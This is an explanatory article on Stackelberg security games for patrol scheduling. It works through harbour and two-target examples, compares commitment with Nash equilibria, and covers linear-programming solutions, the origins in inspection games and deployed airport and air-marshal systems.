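# Stackelberg security games for patrol and interdiction: when commitment helps the defender, and what deployed systems have shown

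## What is a Stackelberg security game?

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model of a guarding problem in which a defender has too few patrols to protect every place at once. The defender moves first by setting the probability that each place has a patrol on any given day. The attacker learns these probabilities and then picks one place to strike. Researchers use the model to calculate patrol schedules, and several security agencies have used these schedules since 2007, beginning with the police at Los Angeles International Airport. The model is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied firms that move before their rivals do.

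### One boat and two piers

Take a harbour with a ferry pier, a cargo pier and a single patrol boat, which can guard one pier a day. An attacker means to strike one of the piers. How good or bad each outcome is for each side can be put on a numerical scale:

| | Boat at the pier (covered) | Boat elsewhere (uncovered) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the ferry pier: defender's payoff | 5 | −20 |
| Attack on the ferry pier: attacker's payoff | −10 | 30 |
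| Attack on the cargo pier: defender's payoff | 0 | −5 |
| Attack on the cargo pier: attacker's payoff | 0 | 10 |

The ferry figures are an example from *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009). The cargo figures are invented to give the attacker a less attractive alternative.

A pure strategy is one definite choice, such as "the boat is always at the ferry pier". An attacker who knows this goes to the cargo pier and gains 10, while the defender loses 5. If the boat is always at the cargo pier, the attacker hits the ferries and the defender loses 20. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over such choices, from which the defender draws each day's actual post. An obvious example is a coin toss between the two piers. An attack on the ferry pier then succeeds half the time and is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 ×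 30 = 10 to the attacker on average, against 5 at the cargo pier. So the attacker strikes the ferry pier, and the defender's average is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−20) = −7.5, which is worse than the −5 from always keeping the boat at the ferry pier. Randomizing helps the defender only if the probabilities fit what each pier is worth to each side.

| Boat's odds (ferry / cargo) | Attacker's average at the ferry pier | Attacker's average at the cargo pier | Attacker strikes | Defender's average |
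|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | −10 | 10 | cargo | −5 |
| 0% / 100% | 30 | 0 | ferry | −20 |
| 50% / 50% | 10 | 5 | ferry | −7.5 |
| 60% / 40% | 6 | 6 | either | −5 (ferry) or −3 (cargo) |
| 61% / 39% | 5.6 | 6.1 | cargo | −3.05 |

At 60/40 the two piers are equally attractive to the attacker, and most of what follows turns on that row.

### The general definition

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, by Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, gives the standard formal definition. The attacker can attack any one of a set of targets, and the defender has a set of resources (boats, dog teams, air marshals) to cover them. Each target *t* has four payoffs: the defender's if *t* is covered, U<sub>d</sub><sup>c</sup>(t), and if it is not, U<sub>d</sub><sup>u</sup>(t), and the attacker's in the same two cases, U<sub>a</sub><sup>c</sup>(t) and U<sub>a</sub><sup>u</sup>(t). The definition requires that,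 at every target, the defender does strictly better with cover than without, and the attacker does strictly worse.

Nothing else enters the payoffs. If a bomb goes off at Terminal 1, the defender's loss is the same whether the patrol was at Terminal 2 or Terminal 3. All that matters about a mixed strategy, then, is the probability it gives each target of being under guard. That probability is the target's coverage, c<sub>t</sub>. If the attacker strikes target *t*, the expected payoffs are

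- defender: c<sub>t</sub> × U<sub>d</sub><sup>c</sup>(t) + (1 − c<sub>t</sub>) × U<sub>d</sub><sup>u</sup>(t)
- attacker: c<sub>t</sub> × U<sub>a</sub><sup>c</sup>(t) + (1 − c<sub>t</sub>) × U<sub>a</sub><sup>u</sup>(t)

If the attacker also randomizes, each player's expected payoff is the average of these amounts across the targets, weighted by the probability that the attacker strikes each one.

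With one boat and two piers, coverage is just the boat's odds. It takes a little more work when a patrol passes several targets. Suppose the harbour has three piers in a row and the boat has time for one of two routes, past piers 1 and 2 or past piers 2 and 3. To find a pier's coverage, add up the probabilities of all the routes that include it:

| | Probability | Pier 1 | Pier 2 | Pier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
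| Route past piers 1 and 2 | 0.5 | yes | yes | no |
| Route past piers 2 and 3 | 0.5 | no | yes | yes |
| Coverage | | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the odds change to 70/30, coverage of piers 1, 2 and 3 becomes 0.7, 1 and 0.3. Both routes include pier 2, so the boat patrols it every day, even if nobody would ever want to attack it. The defender therefore cannot split the boat's time evenly between piers 1 and 3 and leave pier 2 uncovered. Air marshals face a similar limit because a marshal who flies out has to fly back, so their flights come in pairs.

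When patrols are interchangeable and each can go to any single target, the defender has much more freedom. Kiekintveld and colleagues show that any set of coverage probabilities that adds up to the number of patrols can then be produced by some lottery over allocations, as long as no target's probability exceeds 1. Often, many lotteries produce the same probabilities. For example, two boats can cover each of four piers half the time by choosing at random between piers 1 and 2 and piers 3 and 4, or by choosing evenly among all six possible pairs. Both lotteries give the same payoffs in the model. This makes computation much easier. Ten patrols can occupy 100 targets in about 17 trillion ways, but 100 coverage probabilities describe everything about the defender's strategy that affects the payoffs.

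### Best responses and equilibria

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the other player's strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. It is the usual solution for simultaneous play, in which neither side sees the other's strategy before choosing.

The two-pier harbour has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. If the boat is at the ferry pier, the attacker prefers to strike the cargo pier. But if the attacker strikes the cargo pier, the defender prefers to have the boat there, and the attacker would then switch to the ferry pier. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomize. The defender sends the boat to the ferry pier with probability 0.6, which leaves the attacker indifferent between the piers. The attacker strikes the ferry pier with probability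 one sixth and the cargo pier with probability five sixths. This leaves the defender indifferent about where to send the boat, because its presence is worth 25 points in a ferry attack and only 5 in a cargo attack, but the cargo attack is five times as likely. The defender's expected payoff is about −3.33.

A strong Stackelberg equilibrium is the solution when the defender commits first, that is, fixes a strategy before the attacker chooses, in a way the attacker can observe and believe. The attacker makes a best response to the defender's mixed strategy and breaks ties between equally good targets in the defender's favour. Anticipating this, the defender fixes the strategy that gives it the highest payoff. In the harbour that strategy is again 60/40, but now the attacker always goes to the cargo pier and the defender's payoff is −3. Sending the boat to the cargo pier more than 40% of the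 time would drive the attacker to the ferries, and sending it there less often would only weaken the pier under attack. The commitment gain is the defender's payoff from the best commitment minus its payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, which here is the difference between −3 and −3.33.

The usual justification for the tie-breaking condition, repeated in recent work such as *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025), is that the defender can induce the same choice with a slight change in the patrol split and almost no loss, even though the attacker has no reason to help. At 61/39 the attacker strictly prefers the cargo pier, and the defender gets −3.05. At 60.1/39.9 the defender gets −3.005. The condition lets the calculation use the limit of −3 at 60/40. If the attacker instead breaks ties against the defender, as the "weak" Stackelberg equilibrium assumes, the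 defender can get as close to −3 as desired but drops to −5 at exactly 60/40, so no best strategy exists. *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, by Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, gives this as one reason for preferring the strong version, which exists in every such game.

The argument holds only if the attacker notices and acts on a one-point difference in the odds, and the defender has estimated the attacker's payoffs correctly.

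The two solutions differ in what each side must know. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the attacker in a Stackelberg game needs to know only their own payoffs and the defender's odds, while the defender needs to know the attacker's payoffs to predict the response. In a Nash equilibrium, the attacker must also know the defender's payoffs. The one-sixth chance of a ferry attack in the harbour depends entirely on the defender's figures of 25 and 5, which an attacker would have trouble finding out.

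A game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains the other loses. In a zero-sum game, the defender's minimax strategy, which minimizes the attacker's best available payoff, is the same as the maximin strategy, which maximizes the defender's own worst-case payoff. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, traces this to John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 and notes that the optimal commitment also coincides with the maximin strategy. The commitment gain in a zero-sum game is therefore zero.

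Security games are usually not zero-sum, because an attacker may care about things that barely affect the defender, such as the cost of mounting an attack or its propaganda value. In the harbour example, the minimax strategy therefore differs from the maximin one. Minimax odds of 60/40 limit the attacker to an expected payoff of 6, but the defender gets the best worst case from odds of two thirds to one third, which guarantee an expected payoff of −3.33 wherever the attacker strikes.

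### What the attacker can see

"The attacker observes the defender" can mean quite different things, and the harbour gives a different answer for each.

An attacker who sees nothing has to guess, and the game is one of simultaneous play. The defender gets −3.33 in equilibrium.

In a Stackelberg security game, the attacker knows the odds of a patrol being in each place, but not where the patrol will be on the day of the attack. Ordóñez and colleagues justify this assumption because police work is visible, so offenders who watch patrols for long enough can estimate the chance of meeting one in a given place.

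If the attacker can see where the boat is each day before choosing a pier, the boat is never at the pier under attack. With 60/40 odds, the defender loses 5 on six days out of ten and 20 on the other four, an average of −11. The defender should instead always leave the boat at the ferry pier, for −5. Conitzer points out that committing to a mixed strategy is different from randomly choosing which pure strategy to commit to. If the other player sees the result of the draw, the defender's expected payoff is an average over pure commitments, which cannot beat the best of them. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) draws the same distinction between followers who see the specific draw and followers who see only the long-run distribution.

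Authors use the word "Stackelberg" for games that differ in what the attacker knows. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) uses it for a computer network whose intruder knows with certainty which nodes the defender has protected and routes around them. In the patrol literature, it nearly always means that the attacker knows only the probability that each target is protected.

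### Where the model came from

Von Stackelberg's 1934 book, published in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011), described a market in which one firm moves first and the others follow. He modified Augustin Cournot's older model, in which competing firms choose their output at the same time. In von Stackelberg's model, the leading firm chooses a definite quantity without randomizing.

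The idea of a leader who commits to a randomised strategy came out of arms control. In their survey *Inspection Games*, Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir trace a family of models to the disarmament problems of the 1960s. In an early model by Dresher, an inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods, and the inspected party, who can count the inspections already made, decides when to cheat. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, then let the inspector announce a mixed strategy in advance. The inspected party could not do the same, because announcing any chance of cheating would contradict its promise to obey the rules.

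von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, pictures the inspector's commitment as a roulette wheel that decides, with odds anyone can verify, whether an inspection takes place. The wheel makes the odds public and keeps the next spin secret. Maschler found that the inspector should use essentially the same odds as without the announcement, and that the other side would then act legally for as long as inspections remained. He also needed the tie-breaking assumption, and defended it with the same small adjustment of the odds. Decades later von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, extended the analysis from inspections to finite two-player games in general.

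The Los Angeles airport police began using a scheduling program built on the model in August 2007, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service put a related one into limited use in October 2009. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), who built both programs, list the features that make a setting suitable in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*: intelligent players, strategies that other players can observe, targets that differ in value, and too few resources to cover them all. Planners can tell from a map and a staff roster whether patrols are too few, but finding out whether attackers observe the odds of a patrol is much harder.

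## Why can moving first and being watched help a player?

In the harbour example, moving first gained the defender only a third of a point. Conitzer introduces the subject with a game in which each player has two choices, the gain is larger, and its source is easier to see. The leader commits by choosing a row, and the follower responds by choosing a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

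| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays Up, which gives one point more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower can work that out and plays Left, so each gets 1. The leader would get two points more if the follower played Right, but the follower does that only when expecting Down.

If the leader commits to Down and the follower sees this, the follower gets 0 from Left and 1 from Right, so the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2. Switching from Up to Down lowers the leader's payoff by one point, but the follower's switch from Left to Right raises it by two.

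Commitment helps the leader only if it is binding and the follower can see it. A leader who merely announced Down would want to switch back to Up and get 3 once the follower had settled on Right, and a follower who foresees this ignores the announcement. If the leader commits to Down secretly, the follower still expects Up and plays Left, and the leader gets 0, which is worse than not committing.

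The leader can do better than 2 by committing to a mixed strategy. Let *p* be the probability of Down. The follower's average payoff is 1 − *p* from Left and *p* from Right, so the follower prefers Right when *p* is above one half. If the follower plays Right, the leader averages 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 3 − *p*, which falls as *p* rises. The leader therefore wants the lowest *p* at which the follower doesn't prefer Left, which is *p* = ½. The follower is then indifferent, and the leader gets 2.5 if the follower plays Right.

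| Probability of Down | Follower's average from Left | Follower's average from Right | Follower plays | Leader's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Left | 1 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 | Left | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either | 0.5 (Left) or 2.5 (Right) |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 | Right | 2.49 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Right | 2 |

Randomizing backfires if the follower sees each draw, as in the harbour example. The follower then plays Left after Up and Right after Down, so the leader averages only 1.5.

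The leader gains its last half point while the follower loses the same amount. The follower gets 1 in simultaneous play and 1 against a commitment to Down, but only 0.5 against the even mixture. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, worked out when this can happen in two-by-two games without special ties. For the follower to end up below every Nash payoff, the leader must have a strictly dominated strategy, meaning one that, like Down, always gives the leader less than some alternative. The payoff the follower can guarantee alone, here 0.5, must also be lower than the follower's Nash payoff, here 1.

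In other games, commitment helps both players. Leonardos and Melolidakis analyse the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, each player receives that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Each player wants to undercut the other by one, and both name 2 in the only Nash equilibrium. A leader who commits to naming 100, 99 or 97 with equal probability can induce the follower to name 99, and each then receives 98⅓ on average.

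### Why the best mixed commitment is at least as good as any Nash equilibrium

The commitment gain is never negative if the leader may commit to any mixed strategy and the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. In any Nash equilibrium, every action that the follower plays with positive probability is a best response to the leader's strategy, and the leader's Nash payoff is a weighted average of its payoffs from those actions. If the leader commits to that same strategy, the follower picks the best response that gives the leader the highest payoff, which is at least that average. The leader's best commitment is at least as good as this one, so it also gives the leader at least the Nash payoff.

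The harbour example matches the proof exactly. The defender's Nash payoff of −3.33 is a weighted average of −5 and −3, the payoffs from attacks on the two piers. By committing to the same odds, the defender secures −3, the better of the two.

The harbour's defender gains from commitment without changing the patrol, while the leader in the two-by-two game has to switch from a pure strategy to an even mixture. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that, in two-by-two games without special ties, the best commitment can differ from every Nash strategy only if the leader has a strictly dominated strategy. The leader in the two-by-two game has one, Down, but the harbour's defender has none, because each pier is the better post for the boat if the attacker strikes there. Korzhyk and colleagues show that in a large class of security games, as in the harbour, the defender's best commitment is also a Nash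 strategy.

*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves a stronger version of the theorem, in which the best commitment gives the leader at least as much as any correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that both players know and privately tells each player only their own part, and neither player gains by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium corresponds to a correlated equilibrium in which the two parts are drawn independently, but a mediator can often arrange outcomes that independent players cannot reach.

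The reasoning is similar to that for Nash equilibria. When the mediator recommends an action to the follower, the follower can infer the probability of each leader action, and obeying is a best response to those probabilities. The leader's payoff is an average over the possible recommendations, so at least one recommendation gives the leader that average or more. The leader can do without the mediator by committing to the probabilities that go with that recommendation.

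The guarantee does not extend to coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser kind of mediation in which players must decide whether to obey before they hear the advice. In the Traveler's Dilemma, a mediator who tells both players to name 100 half the time and 98 the other half can give each of them 99 on average, slightly more than the 98⅓ from commitment. Von Stengel and Zamir also find that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players.

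### When commitment gains nothing, or loses

A leader who can commit only to a pure strategy may do worse than in simultaneous play. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the leader wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they differ. In simultaneous play, both players randomize evenly and average 0. A leader who commits to heads loses a point every time, because the follower shows tails. A leader who commits to an even mixture averages 0 again, but no more.

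Committing to Down raised the leader's payoff in the first game from 1 to 2, but a mixed strategy does better. Leonardos and Melolidakis show that, special ties aside, a pure strategy that beats every Nash payoff is never the best commitment, so a leader must randomize to gain the most over simultaneous play. If the follower strictly prefers one response to the leader's pure strategy, the leader can shift a little probability to another row without changing that response. In the first game, shifting probability from Down to Up raises the leader's payoff and keeps the follower at Right until the probability reaches one half, where the follower becomes indifferent. If no such shift raises the leader's payoff, the pure strategy is already a best response to the follower's action, so the two form a Nash equilibrium and the strategy does not beat every Nash payoff.

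In a zero-sum game, the best mixed commitment is the maximin strategy, so committing gains the leader nothing over moving simultaneously. Favourable tie-breaking cannot help either, because any two actions that give the follower the same payoff also give the leader the same payoff.

Leonardos and Melolidakis extend this to a wider class of conflicts, called weakly unilaterally competitive games. In these games, a player who gains by changing strategy never helps the other player by doing so, and a change that leaves the player's own payoff the same also leaves the other's the same. The Traveler's Dilemma is not in this class, because if the other player names 100, a player who switches from 2 to 100 gains 96 points and the other player gains 100.

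Whether commitment helps the leader depends on how much the leader cares about which action the follower takes, which has no influence on the leader's choice in simultaneous play. Suppose the leader's payoff drops by eight points whenever the follower takes one particular action. The leader loses those points whatever they do, so the comparison between their own actions stays the same, and so do the Nash equilibria. But inducing the follower to take that action becomes much less attractive. Leonardos and Melolidakis give a pair of games that differ in just this way. Both have a single Nash equilibrium, which gives the leader 3, but the best commitment gives the leader 9⅓ in one game and only 3 in the other.

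The defender in the harbour example can lose the gain from commitment in the same way. If any attack on the cargo pier were two points worse for the defender, the payoff there would be −2 with the boat present and −7 without it. Both sides' Nash equilibrium strategies would stay the same, but at a 60/40 patrol split, an attack on either pier would give the defender −5. The defender would then be indifferent to which pier the attacker chose, and the commitment gain would fall from a third of a point to zero, even though the game would still not be zero-sum.

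### Finding the best commitment

A leader has infinitely many mixed strategies, and trying them one by one soon becomes impractical. Even with probabilities limited to whole percentages, ten pure strategies can be mixed in about 4.3 trillion ways. In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published an exact method that avoids this search by using linear programming, a standard technique for maximizing a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums.

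The method takes the follower's actions one at a time. For each action, a linear program finds the commitment that pays the leader most among all those to which this action is a best response. In symbols, let x<sub>i</sub> be the probability of the leader's action *i*, and let u<sub>L</sub>(i, j) and u<sub>F</sub>(i, j) be the leader's and follower's payoffs when the follower plays *j*. The program for action *j* is:

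- maximize Σ<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub> u<sub>L</sub>(i, j)
- subject to Σ<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub> u<sub>F</sub>(i, j) ≥ Σ<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub> u<sub>F</sub>(i, k) for every other follower action *k*
- with every x<sub>i</sub> at least 0 and Σ<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub> = 1.

Some programs may have no solution, because some of the follower's actions are never a best response. The leader compares the solutions to the others and commits to the one with the highest payoff.

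The two-by-two game needs two programs, one for Left and one for Right, with *p* again as the probability of Down:

| | Program for Left | Program for Right |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize | 1 − *p* | 3 − *p* |
| Follower's constraint | 1 − *p* ≥ *p* | *p* ≥ 1 − *p* |
| Solution | *p* = 0 | *p* = ½ |
| Leader's payoff | 1 | 2.5 |

The leader takes the second solution. Each constraint requires "at least as good" rather than "strictly better", which builds the favourable tie-breaking rule into the calculation.

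There is one program for each follower action, and computers can solve each in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff table. Nash equilibria are harder to compute. Finding even one in a general two-player game is PPAD-complete, which computer scientists take as strong evidence that no fast general method exists, and deciding whether any equilibrium gives the players more than a certain total payoff is NP-complete. Both problems are easy in zero-sum games, where a single linear program solves them. *Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (2026) uses one for a model of two competing robotaxi firms, and the solution is both the first firm's best mixed commitment and part of a Nash equilibrium.

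In a security game, the method needs one program per target. If coverage probabilities can be used in place of allocations, each program needs only one variable per target.

### Ties and the leader's range of payoffs

The table for the two-by-two game has a cliff at one half, where the leader gets 2.5 if the follower plays Right and 0.5 if the follower plays Left. A leader can step back from the edge, as the harbour's defender could at 61/39. Some games do not allow even that:

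| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Down | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |

If the leader commits to Down, the follower gets 0 in either column, and a follower who breaks ties in the leader's favor plays Left, which gives the leader 3. But if the leader plays Up with any positive probability, Right is strictly better for the follower, and the leader gets at most 2. The leader therefore can't induce the follower to play Left by adjusting its commitment slightly.

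von Stengel and Zamir describe what a leader can expect in general. The leader's equilibrium payoffs, over all the ways in which an indifferent follower might behave, form an interval. Its upper end is the payoff under favourable tie-breaking. Its lower end is what the leader can secure, or at least approach, against any follower who plays a best response. In the last game the interval runs from 2 to 3. In the earlier one it is the single point 2.5, because the leader can make Right the follower's only best response by raising *p* a little above one half.

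The interval is a single point in every non-degenerate game, meaning one where no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than it has actions with positive probability. It can be wider only if some follower action is weakly dominated (never better than another and sometimes worse), like Left in the last table, or if two actions always give the follower the same payoff. The general theorem then guarantees only that the upper end of the interval is at least as high as the leader's best Nash payoff, and the lower end at least as high as the worst. In an extreme case, the follower gets 1 whatever happens, while the leader gets −1 or 2 in the top row and −2 or 0 in the bottom. The leader plays the top row with or without commitment and can receive anything from −1 to 2, so moving first guarantees no more than the worst Nash equilibrium.

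All this assumes a follower who cares only about the average payoff. A follower who dislikes risk may strictly prefer mixing two actions to playing either one alone. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) gives an example in which the leader wants the follower to mix evenly, but at every nearby commitment where the follower has a single best response, that response is a pure action. The leader therefore can't bring the follower closer to the even mixture by adjusting the probabilities it commits to.

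Even where a small adjustment works, the leader's payoff can still drop sharply if the follower switches to another response, and this is normal for mixed commitments. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove that when both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, there is, with probability one, a single best commitment. Either it is pure and the follower has no tied response that would hurt the leader, or it is mixed and the follower has such a response.

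The linear programs suggest why. For any fixed response by the follower, the leader's payoff changes at a constant rate as the leader changes the probabilities of its actions, so the maximum lies at a corner of the region where that response is best for the follower. At a corner, either the leader plays a pure strategy or another response is equally good for the follower.

The leader can partly protect itself against a follower's mistake by committing further from the point where the follower is indifferent. At *p* = 0.51 the follower prefers Right by only 0.02, and a follower who carelessly plays Left leaves the leader with 0.49. At *p* = 0.6 the follower prefers Right by 0.2, and the leader gets 2.4, which is 0.1 below the maximum. Bulinski and colleagues likewise warn against relying on favourable tie-breaking in security games when the best commitment is mixed. Their theorem does not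 strictly cover most security games, because the same payoffs recur across many allocations instead of varying independently. The harbour example does behave as they describe, since an unfavourable tie-break at 60/40 hurts the defender.

### A solution concept, or a different game?

Game theorists disagree about how to classify the leader's payoff of 2.5. Some would say that it is an equilibrium payoff of a larger game, in which the leader first chooses *p* and the follower then responds. On this view, the leader gets more than 1 because the rules have changed, and a separate concept of optimal commitment adds nothing to ordinary equilibrium analysis of the new rules.

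Conitzer agrees that the larger game is a correct description, and finds it a natural one for pure commitments. The leader picks one of two rows, the follower picks a column, and the whole game fits in a small diagram. A mixed commitment lets the leader choose among infinitely many probabilities, so the diagram no longer fits on paper or in a computer's memory. It also obscures the fact that these moves are all mixtures of just two actions. Approximating the game with a finite grid brings back the trillions of candidates that the linear programs avoid by starting from the original payoff table.

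Conitzer's other argument is that optimal mixed commitments and Nash equilibria both reduce to maximin strategies in zero-sum games, so each is a way of extending von Neumann's solution to games in which the players' interests partly coincide. People who regard commitment only as an equilibrium of a larger game tend to see Nash equilibrium as the only extension. The argument has some historical support, because von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern explained their solution of zero-sum games by imagining a version in which one player chooses a mixed strategy first and the other sees the odds but not the draw. Leonardos and Melolidakis trace their approach to that device and ask whether a general theory of games could start from it instead of from equilibrium. Correlated equilibrium is likewise a Nash equilibrium of a larger game, one with a mediator, and game theorists still find it useful to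 study as a concept in its own right.

Conitzer's argument is strongest as a point about method, since nobody disputes the payoffs. The opposing view usefully makes explicit that one player must move first, commit to a strategy and let the other observe it. Leonardos and Melolidakis concede that theorists have no conclusive explanation of which player gets to lead. In patrol work, the defender usually leads because patrols are visible and attackers keep their plans secret.

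## Does commitment change the patrol, or only the attacker's choice?

In a large class of security games, as in the two-pier harbour, the same patrol plan is right whether or not anyone is watching, so the defender doesn't need to know which is the case to choose it.

### One patrol and two targets

Suppose a single patrol can guard one of two targets each day. If the attacker hits target 1 while it is unguarded, the attacker gains 4 and the defender loses 3. If the attacker hits target 2 while it is unguarded, the attacker gains 2 and the defender loses 6. If the patrol is at the target under attack, both sides get 0. The attacker would rather hit target 1, and the defender would much rather lose target 1 than target 2.

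If *c* is the coverage of target 1, then target 2 has coverage 1 − *c*. The attacker averages 4(1 − *c*) at target 1 and 2*c* at target 2, and these are equal at *c* = 2/3.

| Coverage (target 1 / target 2) | Attacker's average at target 1 | Attacker's average at target 2 | Attacker strikes | Defender's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | 4 | 0 | target 1 | −3 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 2 | 1 | target 1 | −1.5 |
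| 0.66 / 0.34 | 1.36 | 1.32 | target 1 | −1.02 |
| 2/3 / 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | either | −1 (target 1) or −4 (target 2) |
| 1 / 0 | 0 | 2 | target 2 | −6 |

A defender who commits should raise the coverage of target 1 as far as possible without driving the attacker to target 2. That coverage is two thirds, or slightly less, and it gives the defender a payoff of −1.

In simultaneous play, as in the harbour example, each side randomises so that the other is indifferent between the two targets. The defender therefore again covers target 1 two thirds of the time and target 2 one third. Covering the attacked target raises the defender's payoff by 3 at target 1 and by 6 at target 2, so the attacker keeps the defender indifferent by striking target 1 two thirds of the time and target 2 one third. The defender's expected payoff is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × (−4) = −2.

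The commitment gain is therefore 1. It comes from a third of the attacks moving from target 2, where the defender loses 4 on average, to target 1, where the defender loses 1, and not from a better patrol. The attacker gets 4/3 in both cases, so he is indifferent between them.

An even split gives the defender −1.5 if the attacker can see it, which beats the −2 from the optimal split in simultaneous play. If the attacker can't see it and keeps to the equilibrium odds, the even split gives −2, like every other split. So of the one-point difference between −2 and −1, half comes from being observed and half from getting the odds right. A trial that replaced an even split with the optimal one, when attackers could observe both, would measure only the second half-point, so it would test the calculation of the odds but not the value of commitment.

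In a zero-sum version of the game, the defender loses 4 from an uncovered attack on target 1 and 2 from one on target 2. The optimal coverage is still two thirds and one third, but the defender now loses 4/3 on average whichever target is attacked. The defender therefore gains nothing by committing, as in every zero-sum game.

Changing only what the defender stands to lose at target 2 gives a range of results:

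| Defender's loss if target 2 is hit uncovered | Optimal coverage | Attacker's Nash odds of striking target 1 | Defender's Nash payoff | Defender's payoff with commitment | Commitment gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2/3 / 1/3 | 1/5 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 2/3 / 1/3 | 1/3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2/3 / 1/3 | 2/3 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| 600 | 2/3 / 1/3 | 200/201 | −2.99 | −1 | 1.99 |

The patrol is the same in every row. Even a defender who would lose 600 at target 2 guards it only a third of the time. With commitment, this is safe as long as the attacker responds as predicted, because a slight shift in the patrol odds makes target 1 the attacker's better choice. The gain from commitment is largest when the defender's losses differ most among the targets the attacker finds equally attractive, and it disappears when those losses are the same.

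### Why the patrol stays the same

Korzhyk and colleagues prove that when the attacker strikes a single target, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly the minimax strategies. These depend only on the attacker's payoffs, so changing the defender's losses did not change the patrol.

This is well known for zero-sum games, but security games can be far from zero-sum. If the defender splits coverage evenly in the two-target game, an attacker who switches from target 2 to target 1 raises their own average payoff from 1 to 2 and the defender's from −3 to −1.5. A switch that benefits both players is impossible in zero-sum games and in the wider class of weakly unilaterally competitive games.

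The proof pairs each security game with a zero-sum game. The attacker's payoffs stay as they are, and the defender's become their negatives. Let b<sub>t</sub> be the amount by which cover at target *t* improves the defender's payoff in the original game, and k<sub>t</sub> the amount by which it lowers the attacker's. If the attacker strikes target *t* with probability a<sub>t</sub>, a change in coverage from *c* to *c′* changes the defender's payoff by

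- Σ<sub>t</sub> a<sub>t</sub> (c′<sub>t</sub> − c<sub>t</sub>) b<sub>t</sub> in the original game
- Σ<sub>t</sub> ā<sub>t</sub> (c′<sub>t</sub> − c<sub>t</sub>) k<sub>t</sub> in the zero-sum game, where ā<sub>t</sub> is the attacker's probability there.

Let ā<sub>t</sub> be proportional to a<sub>t</sub>b<sub>t</sub>/k<sub>t</sub>. The two sums then differ only by a positive factor, so the defender ranks all patrols in the same order in both games. The attacker has the same payoffs in both games and strikes the same set of targets with different probabilities, so the attacker's strategy is still a best response. Each Nash equilibrium of one game therefore corresponds to a Nash equilibrium of the other with an identical patrol. In the zero-sum game, the defender's Nash strategies are the minimax strategies, which are determined by the attacker's payoffs and so are the same in both games.

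In the two-target example, the attacker's original probabilities of choosing targets 1 and 2 are 2/3 and 1/3. Multiplying them by b<sub>t</sub>/k<sub>t</sub>, which is 3/4 at target 1 and 3 at target 2, gives 1/2 and 1. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 1/3 and 2/3, the attacker's equilibrium probabilities in the zero-sum version.

The same pairing shows that Nash equilibria in security games are interchangeable. If a game has several, any defender strategy from one forms an equilibrium with any attacker strategy from another, so the defender doesn't risk a mismatch by choosing the wrong one. Many other games lack this property. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are fine if both keep left or both keep right, but they crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

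The attacker gets the same payoff in every Nash equilibrium, but the defender's payoff can vary. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which one patrol can cover either of two targets, and the defender's only equilibrium strategy is to keep it at target 1. The defender gets 1 if target 1 is attacked while covered, 2 if target 2 is attacked while covered, and 0 if the attacked target is uncovered. With the patrol at target 1, the attacker gets 1 from attacking either target. In one equilibrium, the attacker always strikes target 1 and the defender gets 1. In another, the attacker strikes target 1 two thirds of the time and target 2 otherwise, and the defender gets 2/3. The best commitment gives the defender 1, so commitment gains the defender nothing over the first equilibrium and 1/3 over the second.

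None of this shows that the best commitment is a Nash strategy. To prove that, Korzhyk and colleagues need to assume the subset property, that a patrol able to cover a set of targets may also cover any part of it. Dog teams that each guard one airport terminal satisfy this property automatically.

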